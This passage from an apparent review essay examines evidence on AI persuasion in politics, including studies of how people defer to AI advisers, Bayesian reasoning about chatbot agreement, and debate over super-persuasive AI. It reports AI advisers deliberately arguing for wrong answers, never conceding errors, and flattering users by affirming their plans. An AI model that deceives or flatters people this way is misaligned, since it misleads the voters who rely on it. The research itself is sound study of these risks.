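In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI had been winning voters over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

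This shows little more than that the advertisements did not give Republicans a decisive advantage. In the experiments, AI had its largest effects in conversation, which these advertisements did not involve. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

Tadepalli gives more relevant evidence from a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is two or three of every thousand voters texted, but they spent far more time with the chatbot than most participants in experiments did.

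OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and those may have been clumsier than the ones it missed.

Tadepalli and Simon both say it is hard to get people's attention, though Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder. People in an experiment have agreed to read long messages, but a voter can delete a text without opening it. Reaching voters also costs money, which limits how much a campaign saves by having AI write its messages almost for free. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a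 chatbot and $100 with traditional methods.

Attention is a much smaller obstacle when citizens start the conversation themselves. Adam Johnson, who spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT, gave it far more attention than participants in these experiments had to give. The main difference from the experiments is that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had instructed ChatGPT to persuade him to support a candidate.

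## Do people respond to the quality of an AI's advice?

*Discernment* means being persuaded more by sound arguments than by unsound ones. A citizen who asks an AI adviser about a rent cap, for example, would do best to accept its good arguments and reject its bad ones. Becoming harder to persuade in general does not make her more discerning, because she then rejects good advice as well as bad.

To measure discernment, researchers have to vary the quality of the advice and see whether its effect changes. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) points out that a change of opinion after talking to an AI may come from deference to a machine's authority rather than the quality of its arguments.

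### Advice with and without reasons

One way to separate the two is to remove the reasons from the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing him, either with or without a supporting argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had written it, or to an unnamed moral adviser.

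When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of the people it advised to push thought that pushing was right, compared with 27% of those it advised not to. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%. The argument made no detectable difference, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or the moral adviser. People found advice with an argument more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma and decide afterwards that it was plausible.

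Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. In their third study, 663 people in the UK rated what should be done on a 100-point scale, tried a chatbot, and then read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One group was given sensible reasons for the recommendation, a second was given only a restatement of the problem, and a third was given absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

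The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons, it moved them roughly 10 points, judging by the published averages, but the difference between these two results could be due to chance. With absurd reasons, it moved people 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow an AI's recommendation if the advice "seems good enough", and stop when they notice something clearly wrong with it.

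This discernment is limited. People can spot an absurd claim about sentient laptops, but they probably wouldn't spot a false figure about rental housing, which looks just like a true one. However, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from good reasons, because it had only enough participants to reliably detect a difference of about 8 points or more. Reasons may also matter more in politics than they did in this study. Most people can work out for themselves why they might want an extra $100, but an argument about rent control may contain facts that a voter has never heard. In the political experiments, conversations with more facts tended to be more persuasive.

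### Does the adviser's standing matter?

If people are deferring to the AI, its standing as a source should affect how much its advice persuades them, but in two other studies by Landes and colleagues it did not. The first study attributed the same advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy. People thought the philosopher's advice was more reliable, but it was no more persuasive.

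In the second study, 490 people put their own questions to a chatbot that gave either useful or useless answers. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated the useless version much lower. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on a moral dilemma, recommending the selfish choice to some people and the altruistic choice to others. The two kinds of advice moved people about 24 points apart when the chatbot had been useful and 29 points apart when it had been useless, but the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Ignoring the chatbot's poor record would make sense if people were weighing the reasons it gave, but the third study suggests they did little of that.

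Research on conspiracy theories has found something similar. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI reduced such beliefs about as much when people thought it was a human expert as when they thought it was an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, takes this as a sign that the quality of the arguments persuaded people. That may be right, but the result would look the same if people trusted an AI about as much as an expert. A later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, also compared "AI" and "human" labels and concluded that chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI, which suggests that the AI label may be a slight handicap. In transcripts from an earlier study of this kind, Wardle and colleagues found that some people resisted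 because they thought the chatbot was naive. One complained that it "takes anything that is written out or told to you as the truth".

People seem to care which political side an AI is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read this as well as a description of the political donations of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photo of him with a politician from that party.

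Without a warning, people's agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. A general notice that AI systems may be biased made no difference.

People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but the study cannot show that the warning made them more discerning, because no group heard bad arguments. In the warning, Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, and neither statement helps anyone work out what rent control does to housing. The study does show that people who saw the warning became less willing to accept the economists' view from an AI that was trying to present it truthfully.

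It is unclear why political bias would matter when a record of useless answers did not. People may be quicker to reject an adviser that seems to be against them than one that seems incompetent. The two studies also differed in their subjects and in many other ways.

### Learning from an adviser's record

People who use the same chatbot every week could learn how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

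The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations. A helpful adviser always argued for the correct answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the feedback conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer.

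| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: Static hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Static hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. People who had just seen the AI get four answers wrong still followed it 61% of the time, though about 40% would have switched by guessing. Without feedback, the AI's record made no difference to whether people followed it.

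The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The test was also harder, because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a correct answer. With feedback, students followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

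So people can learn which adviser is reliable if somebody tells them who was right. But after feedback showed students that a helpful adviser had got four answers right, two thirds of them believed it when it was wrong, compared with only 38% of students who got no feedback. The students it persuaded after feedback had been 95% sure, on average, of the correct answer. Learning that the adviser was reliable had made students worse at judging this particular argument.

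Instead of a conversation, some students in this experiment saw only a hint, a fixed message naming an answer. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but when students received feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too. People may have learned that the adviser's answers were usually right, much as they might learn to trust a weather forecast, without developing any rapport with it.

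In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five conversations, people agreed with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. A record of helpful advice clearly increased agreement only with the AI. But the human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations even when they were arguing for the correct answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Because these advisers were strangers with no particular expertise, the experiment does not show how an AI would compare with a human expert, such as a physicist.

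The AI was also highly persuasive in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they learn of its mistakes.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Someone who knows nothing about an adviser's record may still notice that an argument is wrong. To test this, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. This 10-point difference in how often the AI persuaded people is probably the most direct measure of discernment in any of these studies, though it concerns only whether the conclusion was true, not whether every step of the argument was sound.

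The estimated advantage grew with people's prior confidence in their own answer, from about 1 point for those who were 50% confident to 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the difference arose because, among people who were already right, the more confident were harder to mislead. This fits Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance towards content. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right. When participants were at least 90% confident, 45% of their answers were wrong.

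Correct advice was no more persuasive than wrong advice when the adviser gave only a hint, so something in the conversation must have exposed the weaker arguments. GPT-4.5, which the first three experiments used, occasionally conceded when defending a wrong answer but almost never when defending a correct one. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, never conceded. It persuaded 78% of people to accept correct answers and 63% to accept wrong ones, a difference that might be due to chance. Human advisers persuaded 65% and 33%, respectively. If better persuaders are also better at defending false claims, the advantage of correct advice may shrink as AI systems improve.

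In the third experiment, students who received no feedback rejected many of the AI's false arguments in the first four conversations. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, they trusted the unhelpful adviser as much as other students trusted the helpful one.

### Feedback in politics

People can seldom check political advice against a known answer. Suppose an AI adviser tells our voter that a rent cap will reduce the supply of rental housing in her city. Diamond and colleagues' study of San Francisco came out 25 years after the law changed, and tenants' campaigners had already disputed an earlier version of the study. If rents rise in her own city, supporters of the cap can say that they would have risen further without it, and she can't easily check that claim. She is in much the same position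 as the students who got no feedback, for whom four wrong answers in a row did not reduce an adviser's influence.

She can get quick feedback on some claims, such as how a senator voted on a bill. But an AI that is good at looking up votes may be bad at predicting rents. The 67% result also shows that a good record can make a wrong argument more convincing.

A voter who does notice an AI's mistakes may misjudge their cause. In the first experiment, somebody had instructed the unhelpful adviser to mislead participants, but those who used it thought accidental errors were about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception. A covert advocate could probably pass off many of its false claims as ordinary AI errors.

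These experiments used puzzles with known answers, and most of the participants were students who earned nothing extra for being right. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results apply to politics, where people hold views that are part of their identity. Such views are probably harder to change than an opinion about billiard balls. But feedback might also have less effect in politics, since a voter who distrusts economists can dismiss their assessment of her AI adviser.

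### Liking an adviser and following it

Asking people what they think of AI is not a reliable way to find out whether they defer to it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants' opinions of their adviser were a poor guide to its influence. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision first with a version of ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

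People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But those who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a human and £30.40 for those who got no advice. These differences could be due to chance.

Nobody had told the AI to persuade people, so this doesn't show that they can resist an AI they admire. The sums it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. When asked the same question outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People also tended to see advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, which is a bad sign for discernment because an adviser can agree with someone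 and still be wrong.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, found that people had some interest in AI advisers that disagreed with them. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite. Asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, people picked the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

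This is weak evidence that people care more about an adviser's reasons than about its verdict. When two advisers made the same recommendation, people showed no clear preference for the one that shared their values. The study also had no fourth adviser that recommended the opposite for different reasons, so the 40% may only mean that people like to hear the other side. And the study measured whom people would ask, not whether they could tell a good argument from a bad one.

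The participants were more cautious about letting an AI act for them than about consulting one. They turned down all three advisers 12% of the time when they would consult one about a new task, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. People who ask a chatbot how to vote are only consulting it, because they fill in the ballot themselves.

### How much discernment is there?

The evidence suggests that people can tell good AI advice from bad to some extent, but not very well. They reject advice that is obviously absurd, and they are harder to mislead about things they already know. But in the pooled puzzle experiments, an AI arguing for the wrong answer still persuaded 71% of the people who had disagreed with it, only 10 points fewer than one arguing for the right answer. The gap may be different in politics, where voters may have stronger opinions but fewer facts to test an argument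 against. In the debating experiments, which are the closest political evidence, people could hardly tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. Voters are probably safest asking an AI about subjects they already understand, but people more often ask about things they don't know.

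## Can citizens judge an AI adviser as they judge human experts?

A voter who knows little about housing cannot judge an AI's advice on rent control directly, so she has to judge the adviser. People have the same problem with human experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes a hard version, where a novice must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when she has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use and no time to become an expert herself.

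Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as "blind". A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is. Similarly, a novice may have reasons for thinking that one expert has better grounds than the other, even if she could not assess those grounds herself. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
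2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, offers a procedure for citizens with a high-school education and access to the web. They should ask whether the person making a scientific claim has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to critics. They should then check whether the people who pass these tests agree, by looking for reviews of the research, surveys of experts and reports from leading scientific bodies. Anderson advises citizens to accept a consensus even if a few scientists dissent, and to suspend judgement if there is no consensus.

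Goldman and Anderson were writing about human experts. Suppose our voter asks two chatbots about the rent cap, and one predicts that it will shrink the supply of rental housing while the other predicts it won't.

### Arguments and fluency

Sometimes a novice can assess an argument's premises and see that they support its conclusion. When she can't, Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and gets no rebuttals back, he probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

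AI advisers answer quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls such traits "honest non-signals". A person usually needs organised knowledge to speak fluently about a complicated subject, but a language model states falsehoods as fluently as truths. Its warmth and attention to the user's situation are equally uninformative, because it produces them without effort. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis and allows that people may learn to discount these traits, as they did with advertising.

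AI advisers can also rebut almost anything. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-5 never conceded, even when defending a wrong answer. This weakens one of Anderson's tests, which is whether someone keeps repeating a claim without answering objections. She imagines a man who says there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist lists a series leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man just repeats his claim, and anyone can see that he has not responded. But if he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have passed the test, because his reply would be relevant even though it was false. A language model can nearly always produce a relevant reply, so this test will expose a stubborn person far more often than an unreliable chatbot.

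### When does a second opinion count?

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that a second expert's agreement can be worth nothing. The rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)*

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the voter starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the cap would reduce the supply of rental housing. She asks a chatbot that endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones, and it says supply would fall. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

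She then asks a second, equally reliable chatbot, and it agrees. How much this should change her confidence in the claim depends on how likely the second chatbot was to agree with the first if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false.

| The second chatbot | Agrees if claim is true | Agrees if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
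| Judges independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Copies the first half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A chatbot that always copies another is like the followers in Goldman's example of a guru, who believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Even if the second chatbot copied imperfectly, with a 70% chance of agreeing with the first whether or not the claim was true, the likelihood ratio would still be 1, so its agreement would add no evidence.

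A chatbot that copies another's answer half the time can disagree with it only when it hasn't copied. Its disagreement therefore counts as much as an independent adviser's and returns the voter to even odds. If she suspects that two chatbots partly share their views, she should take more notice when they disagree than when they agree.

Coady's *When experts disagree* accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic is right for a source that would agree with an expert whether or not the expert was right, but real followers may be more discerning. Someone who compared several economists before choosing one to follow may have been more likely to choose one who was right, in which case their agreement is some evidence for that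 economist's view.

Chatbots are unlikely to be fully independent of one another, because companies train them on overlapping text. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* names Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge collection of web data, as sources for chatbots. It is hard for users to know how much this overlap leads chatbots to make the same mistakes. Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that outsiders cannot judge independence even among scientists, who have good reasons to rely on each other and do so to different degrees in different fields.

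The voter can at least ask each chatbot for its sources. If both cite the San Francisco study, she should count it once.

### Whose credentials?

Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypeople to the leaders of a scientific field, and thinks anyone can place a person on this scale with a quick search. An AI adviser has no place on it. Unlike a surgeon's reputation, which belongs to the person who will operate, an AI company's reputation covers many products, and those products change. In the *Science* study, the newer version of GPT-4o was less accurate than the older one, though both had the same name.

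Third parties can assess AI systems directly. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should depend on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. They work for Google, which sells such systems, though this does not make the standards bad. A voter could not apply these standards on her own and would have to rely on somebody's audit. Levy points out that she would then have to decide which assessors to trust. Credentials don't always settle that question. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the people spreading doubt about climate science.

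Credentials are more useful for judging the people an AI adviser cites. The voter can look up the three economists behind the San Francisco study, then look for a survey of their profession. If a survey shows that most economists doubt the benefits of rent control, she no longer has to rely on the chatbot for that claim.

### Interests behind the answers

Information about an expert's interests is often easy to find, and it can matter a lot. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

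A chatbot has no visible stake in whether the rent cap passes, and Maynard thinks this removes one of the main reasons people would normally be suspicious. But developers have stakes, and so do advertisers if they can pay for a place in the answers. Political campaigns have also started trying to shape what chatbots say.

Marketplace reports that Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to seek office, built CampSight, a system that tracks what chatbots say about candidates. Through CampSight, a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district learned that chatbots seemed to have no information about his race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates increasingly ask how to improve what AI says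 about them.

Jordan Haines, who leads the CampSight team, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these answers. He has an obvious reason to think so, and Marketplace reports no measurement of the effect. The Denver candidate probably improved the answers for everyone, including his opponents' supporters. But another campaign could use the same method to spread one-sided material, and voters would then hear its message from an adviser that seemed neutral. The developer might not know this was happening.

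If several chatbots picked up the same material, their agreement would make the problem worse. Goldman has a similar worry about human experts. A bias that affects a whole field is harder for a novice to detect than one expert's financial interest, because the other experts she consults share it.

An AI that openly advocates for one side is easier to judge. A campaign's chatbot will argue against the cap whether or not the cap would do harm, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence either way. The voter can ignore the verdict and consider only the chatbot's reasons.

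### Track records and cognitive islands

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed her car. Levy adds that the driver may be able to tell that her new brake pads work without knowing whether she needed them.

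Someone who uses a chatbot every day soon has a long record of its answers, and experiments suggest that people learn from such a record when they find out which answers were right. But most of those answers may be about recipes and spreadsheets rather than politics. People know roughly what an accountant studied and where her competence ends, but they have no such guide to a language model, which may do well on a hard question and badly on an easy one. When a Marketplace reporter asked ChatGPT about Proposition 4 on the California ballot, it gave information about an old bond measure with the same name, and in Scotland a chatbot made up a candidate.

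In some fields, novices may have no track record they can use to judge experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, describes a "cognitive island" as a subject in which only experts can recognise other experts. Outsiders have no way to test success in the subject itself or in any subject connected to it. Particle physics is not an island, even though few people can judge it, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality probably is one, and suspects that macroeconomics may lack a test that outsiders can use. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists.

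On an island, people have to use their own understanding of a subject to choose their experts. People with reasonable views tend to choose well and learn more, while those with bad views tend to choose experts who share their mistakes, and so become more confident in them. Nguyen calls this second pattern a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

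AI advisers could make the trap easier to fall into. If a chatbot adapts to its user, as ChatGPT seems to have done in the charity experiment, she doesn't have to look for someone who agrees with her. But Nguyen thinks advice can still be useful on an island. An adviser can mention something a person had missed, and she can then see for herself that it matters. Our voter might get that kind of help with what a city owes to future renters, without having to treat the chatbot as an authority on it.

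### Do the criteria help people who trust the wrong sources?

Levy agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's, but argues that these criteria only extend trust that people already have. Both sides of a dispute respect credentials, but from different institutions, and each side accuses the other's experts of bias. So the criteria give little help to someone who has no idea whom to trust, and may mislead someone who trusts the wrong people. Levy compares a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts to a scientist who makes confident pronouncements about someone else's field.

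Anderson's main example is climate change. When she wrote, the first permanent result of a Google search for "global warming" was a Wikipedia article, which linked to a survey of scientific papers. Of these papers, 75% endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, and none rejected it. Levy replies that dissenters attribute this consensus to groupthink, and that an outsider does not know enough about the field to rule that out. This seems to ask too much of the outsider. If she thinks groupthink is unlikely, the consensus should still make her more confident that humans are causing climate change, even if she cannot rule groupthink out.

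The philosopher Johnny Brennan is cautiously optimistic. According to Levy, he suggested in 2020 that novices should pay attention to how they assess experts. Our voter could ask whether she would be equally impressed by an economist's credentials if he supported the cap. Brennan also recognized that the criteria can be hard to apply. He thought the physicist William Happer, who denies that humans are causing climate change, was speaking outside his field, but asked how a novice was supposed to know that. In a later reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Brennan wrote that two critics were right to temper his "already reserved optimism" further.

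Levy's argument probably describes how most people will judge AI advisers. A voter who trusts her city's housing statistics can compare a chatbot's figures with them and trust the chatbot a little more if they match. Someone who trusts a conspiracy website can likewise trust the chatbot a little more if it agrees with the website.

### Tests that are easier with an AI

Goldman notes that novices often hear only a shortened version of an expert's case, and that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses. Our voter has more freedom with a chatbot. She can ask it which buildings the 15% figure covers and what "rental supply" means, and ask again if she doesn't follow the answer. Few economists would have the patience to answer all these questions. But each of the chatbot's replies may contain new claims for her to check.

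She can also ask for the opposite case. A chatbot that has just argued against the cap can then argue for it, and may mention the tenants who were able to stay in their homes. Since it will argue for either side on request, its argument for one side is no evidence that this side is right. The second answer can include things that the first omitted, although both may omit the same thing.

A human expert would remember being asked the same question yesterday, but a chatbot may not carry over information from earlier conversations. If it doesn't, the voter can ask about the cap once as a tenant who supports it and once as a landlord who opposes it. If the chatbot agrees with her both times, she learns nothing about the cap from its agreement. The charity experiment similarly compared ChatGPT's answers to the same question inside and outside a conversation. A chatbot that gives everyone the same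 answer may still be wrong.

Finally, many people can ask a chatbot the same question and compare its answers, whereas a patient cannot send a thousand people with identical symptoms to her cardiologist. If a chatbot favoured one of two equally suitable candidates in 60% of its answers, no single voter could notice, but a few hundred people could by pooling their answers. They would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model, and perhaps also when a campaign changed the web pages the chatbot reads.

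## Is it rational to be moved by a highly persuasive AI?

A voter who cannot tell whether her AI adviser is reliable may judge its claims by how convincing its arguments are. This is often reasonable with people. It is usually harder to make a good case for a false claim than for a true one, so a good case is some evidence that the claim is true. It would be much weaker evidence if an AI could make a good case for anything.

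### When a convincing argument stops being evidence

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, thinks this will happen within our lifetimes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. It will not become equally truthful. Developers can train an AI to persuade because people can tell when something has persuaded them, but often nobody knows enough to tell whether its conclusions are true.
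3. AI will therefore produce persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including many "infelicitous" ones, whose conclusions are false or which give no good reason to believe them.
4. These will come to make up a large share of the persuasive arguments that people meet.
5. The fact that an argument is persuasive will then no longer be a good sign that it is sound.

Deller concludes that many beliefs people form through argument will lose their justification. In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, a commentary on Deller's paper, McKenna (2026) agrees that a belief formed this way would not be knowledge, even if it happened to be true.

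Philosophers call information an *undercutting defeater* if it removes a reason's support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Suppose your kitchen clock shows three. If your phone shows four, you have what *Defeater Goes External* (2017) calls an overriding defeater, a reason to think that it isn't three. If you learn instead that the clock stopped last night, you have an undercutting defeater, because you lose your reason for thinking it is three, although it may still be three.

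Deller compares persuasive arguments to diamonds. A thermal test could tell diamonds from fakes until the 1990s, when manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, which also passes the test. A stone that passes may still be a diamond, but passing is weaker evidence once the market is full of moissanite. A few pieces of moissanite would not have spoiled the test. Similarly, Deller claims that a large share of persuasive arguments will be wrong, which goes further than the old sceptical point that any argument might be.

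### What is being convinced worth?

Suppose our voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the rent cap would reduce the supply of rental housing. She asks an AI to argue that it would, and finds the argument convincing. By Bayes' rule, how much this should move her depends on how often the AI argues convincingly for true claims and how often it does so for false ones.

If a citizen thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, how far an AI's persuasive argument should move her depends on how often the AI can produce one for a false claim. If it can do so for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the odds that the claim is true become 90 to 30, a probability of 75%. If it can do so for 85% of false claims, the odds are 90 to 85, only about 51%. Her confidence should be lower in the second case because the AI is better at arguing for false claims and no better at arguing for true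 ones.

| True claims get a convincing argument | False claims get one | Her belief if convinced | Her belief if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 81% | 71% | 53% | 40% |

The last row uses the rates at which Jones and colleagues found that an AI persuaded people of correct and incorrect answers to puzzles. That row is much closer to the second than to the first. Participants in their first experiment discussed a question they had been unsure about. Afterward, their average confidence in their answers had risen from 21% to 76%, while the share who were right had gone from 51% to 47%.

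The right-hand column shows that people can learn more when an AI fails to convince them than when it succeeds. If an AI that can argue well for almost anything cannot make a decent case for a claim, the claim is probably weak.

This also gives the voter a reason to ask for both sides. If her reactions to the two arguments are independent, the figures in the second row imply that she will find exactly one side convincing about 22% of the time, and that side will be right in 61% of those cases. Usually both sides will convince her and she will return to 50%, which is at least the correct probability given what she has heard.

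What holds for puzzles may not hold for political claims. The nearest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, whose participants discussed conspiracy theories that were nearly all false. In their first study, an AI with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), perhaps partly because they had picked theories they already found somewhat credible. Still, participants who judged truth by how strong an argument seemed would have done slightly worse than chance.

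Very large changes of mind looked more promising. The AI moved belief by at least 40 points in 16% of the people it argued out of a theory, but in only 7% of those it argued into one. Some of this gap may arise because people started at 55 on average, which left more room on the scale to move down than up.

### Persuasive power or sheer quantity?

McKenna accepts that the defeater is a real danger but thinks Deller has mistaken its source. Deller's argument depends on AI becoming much more persuasive than people, and there may be limits to how persuadable people are. McKenna assumes only that AI can write arguments about as good as the ones people already write, in numbers too large for anyone to examine properly. Campaigns, companies and activists on every side can now produce such arguments for almost nothing, and since the conclusions contradict one another, many of the arguments must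 be bad.

Suppose a single argument for a false claim convinces our voter 30% of the time, as in the first row of the table. If she reads five, and her reactions to them are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will convince her. For a true claim the chance is almost 100%. So if she knows only that at least one argument convinced her, her confidence in the claim should rise only from 50% to about 55%, even though each argument is no more persuasive than before. She would learn more by also counting the arguments that didn't convince her. But she can't do that if a campaign tests its arguments on other people and sends her only the most convincing one.

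The contest with champion debaters supports McKenna's diagnosis, because the AI systems lost their lead once they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do. The diamond example supports it too, because moissanite could make the thermal test unreliable just by being common, without passing it any better than a diamond does.

McKenna also asks whether Deller's argument would imply that nobody learns anything from intellectuals. They too are good at producing persuasive arguments, and they reach incompatible conclusions, so many of their arguments must be bad. McKenna thinks Deller's best answer is that intellectuals write slowly, so there are fewer of their arguments around. That answer makes the difference between them and AI one of degree. It also leaves open the less comfortable possibility that a clever book on an unfamiliar subject was never very strong evidence by itself.

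### McKenna's reply to the charge of irrationality

McKenna's earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids*, discusses what he calls the Rationality Argument, which is that letting an AI persuade you is irrational, or at least less rational than forming your views in some other way.

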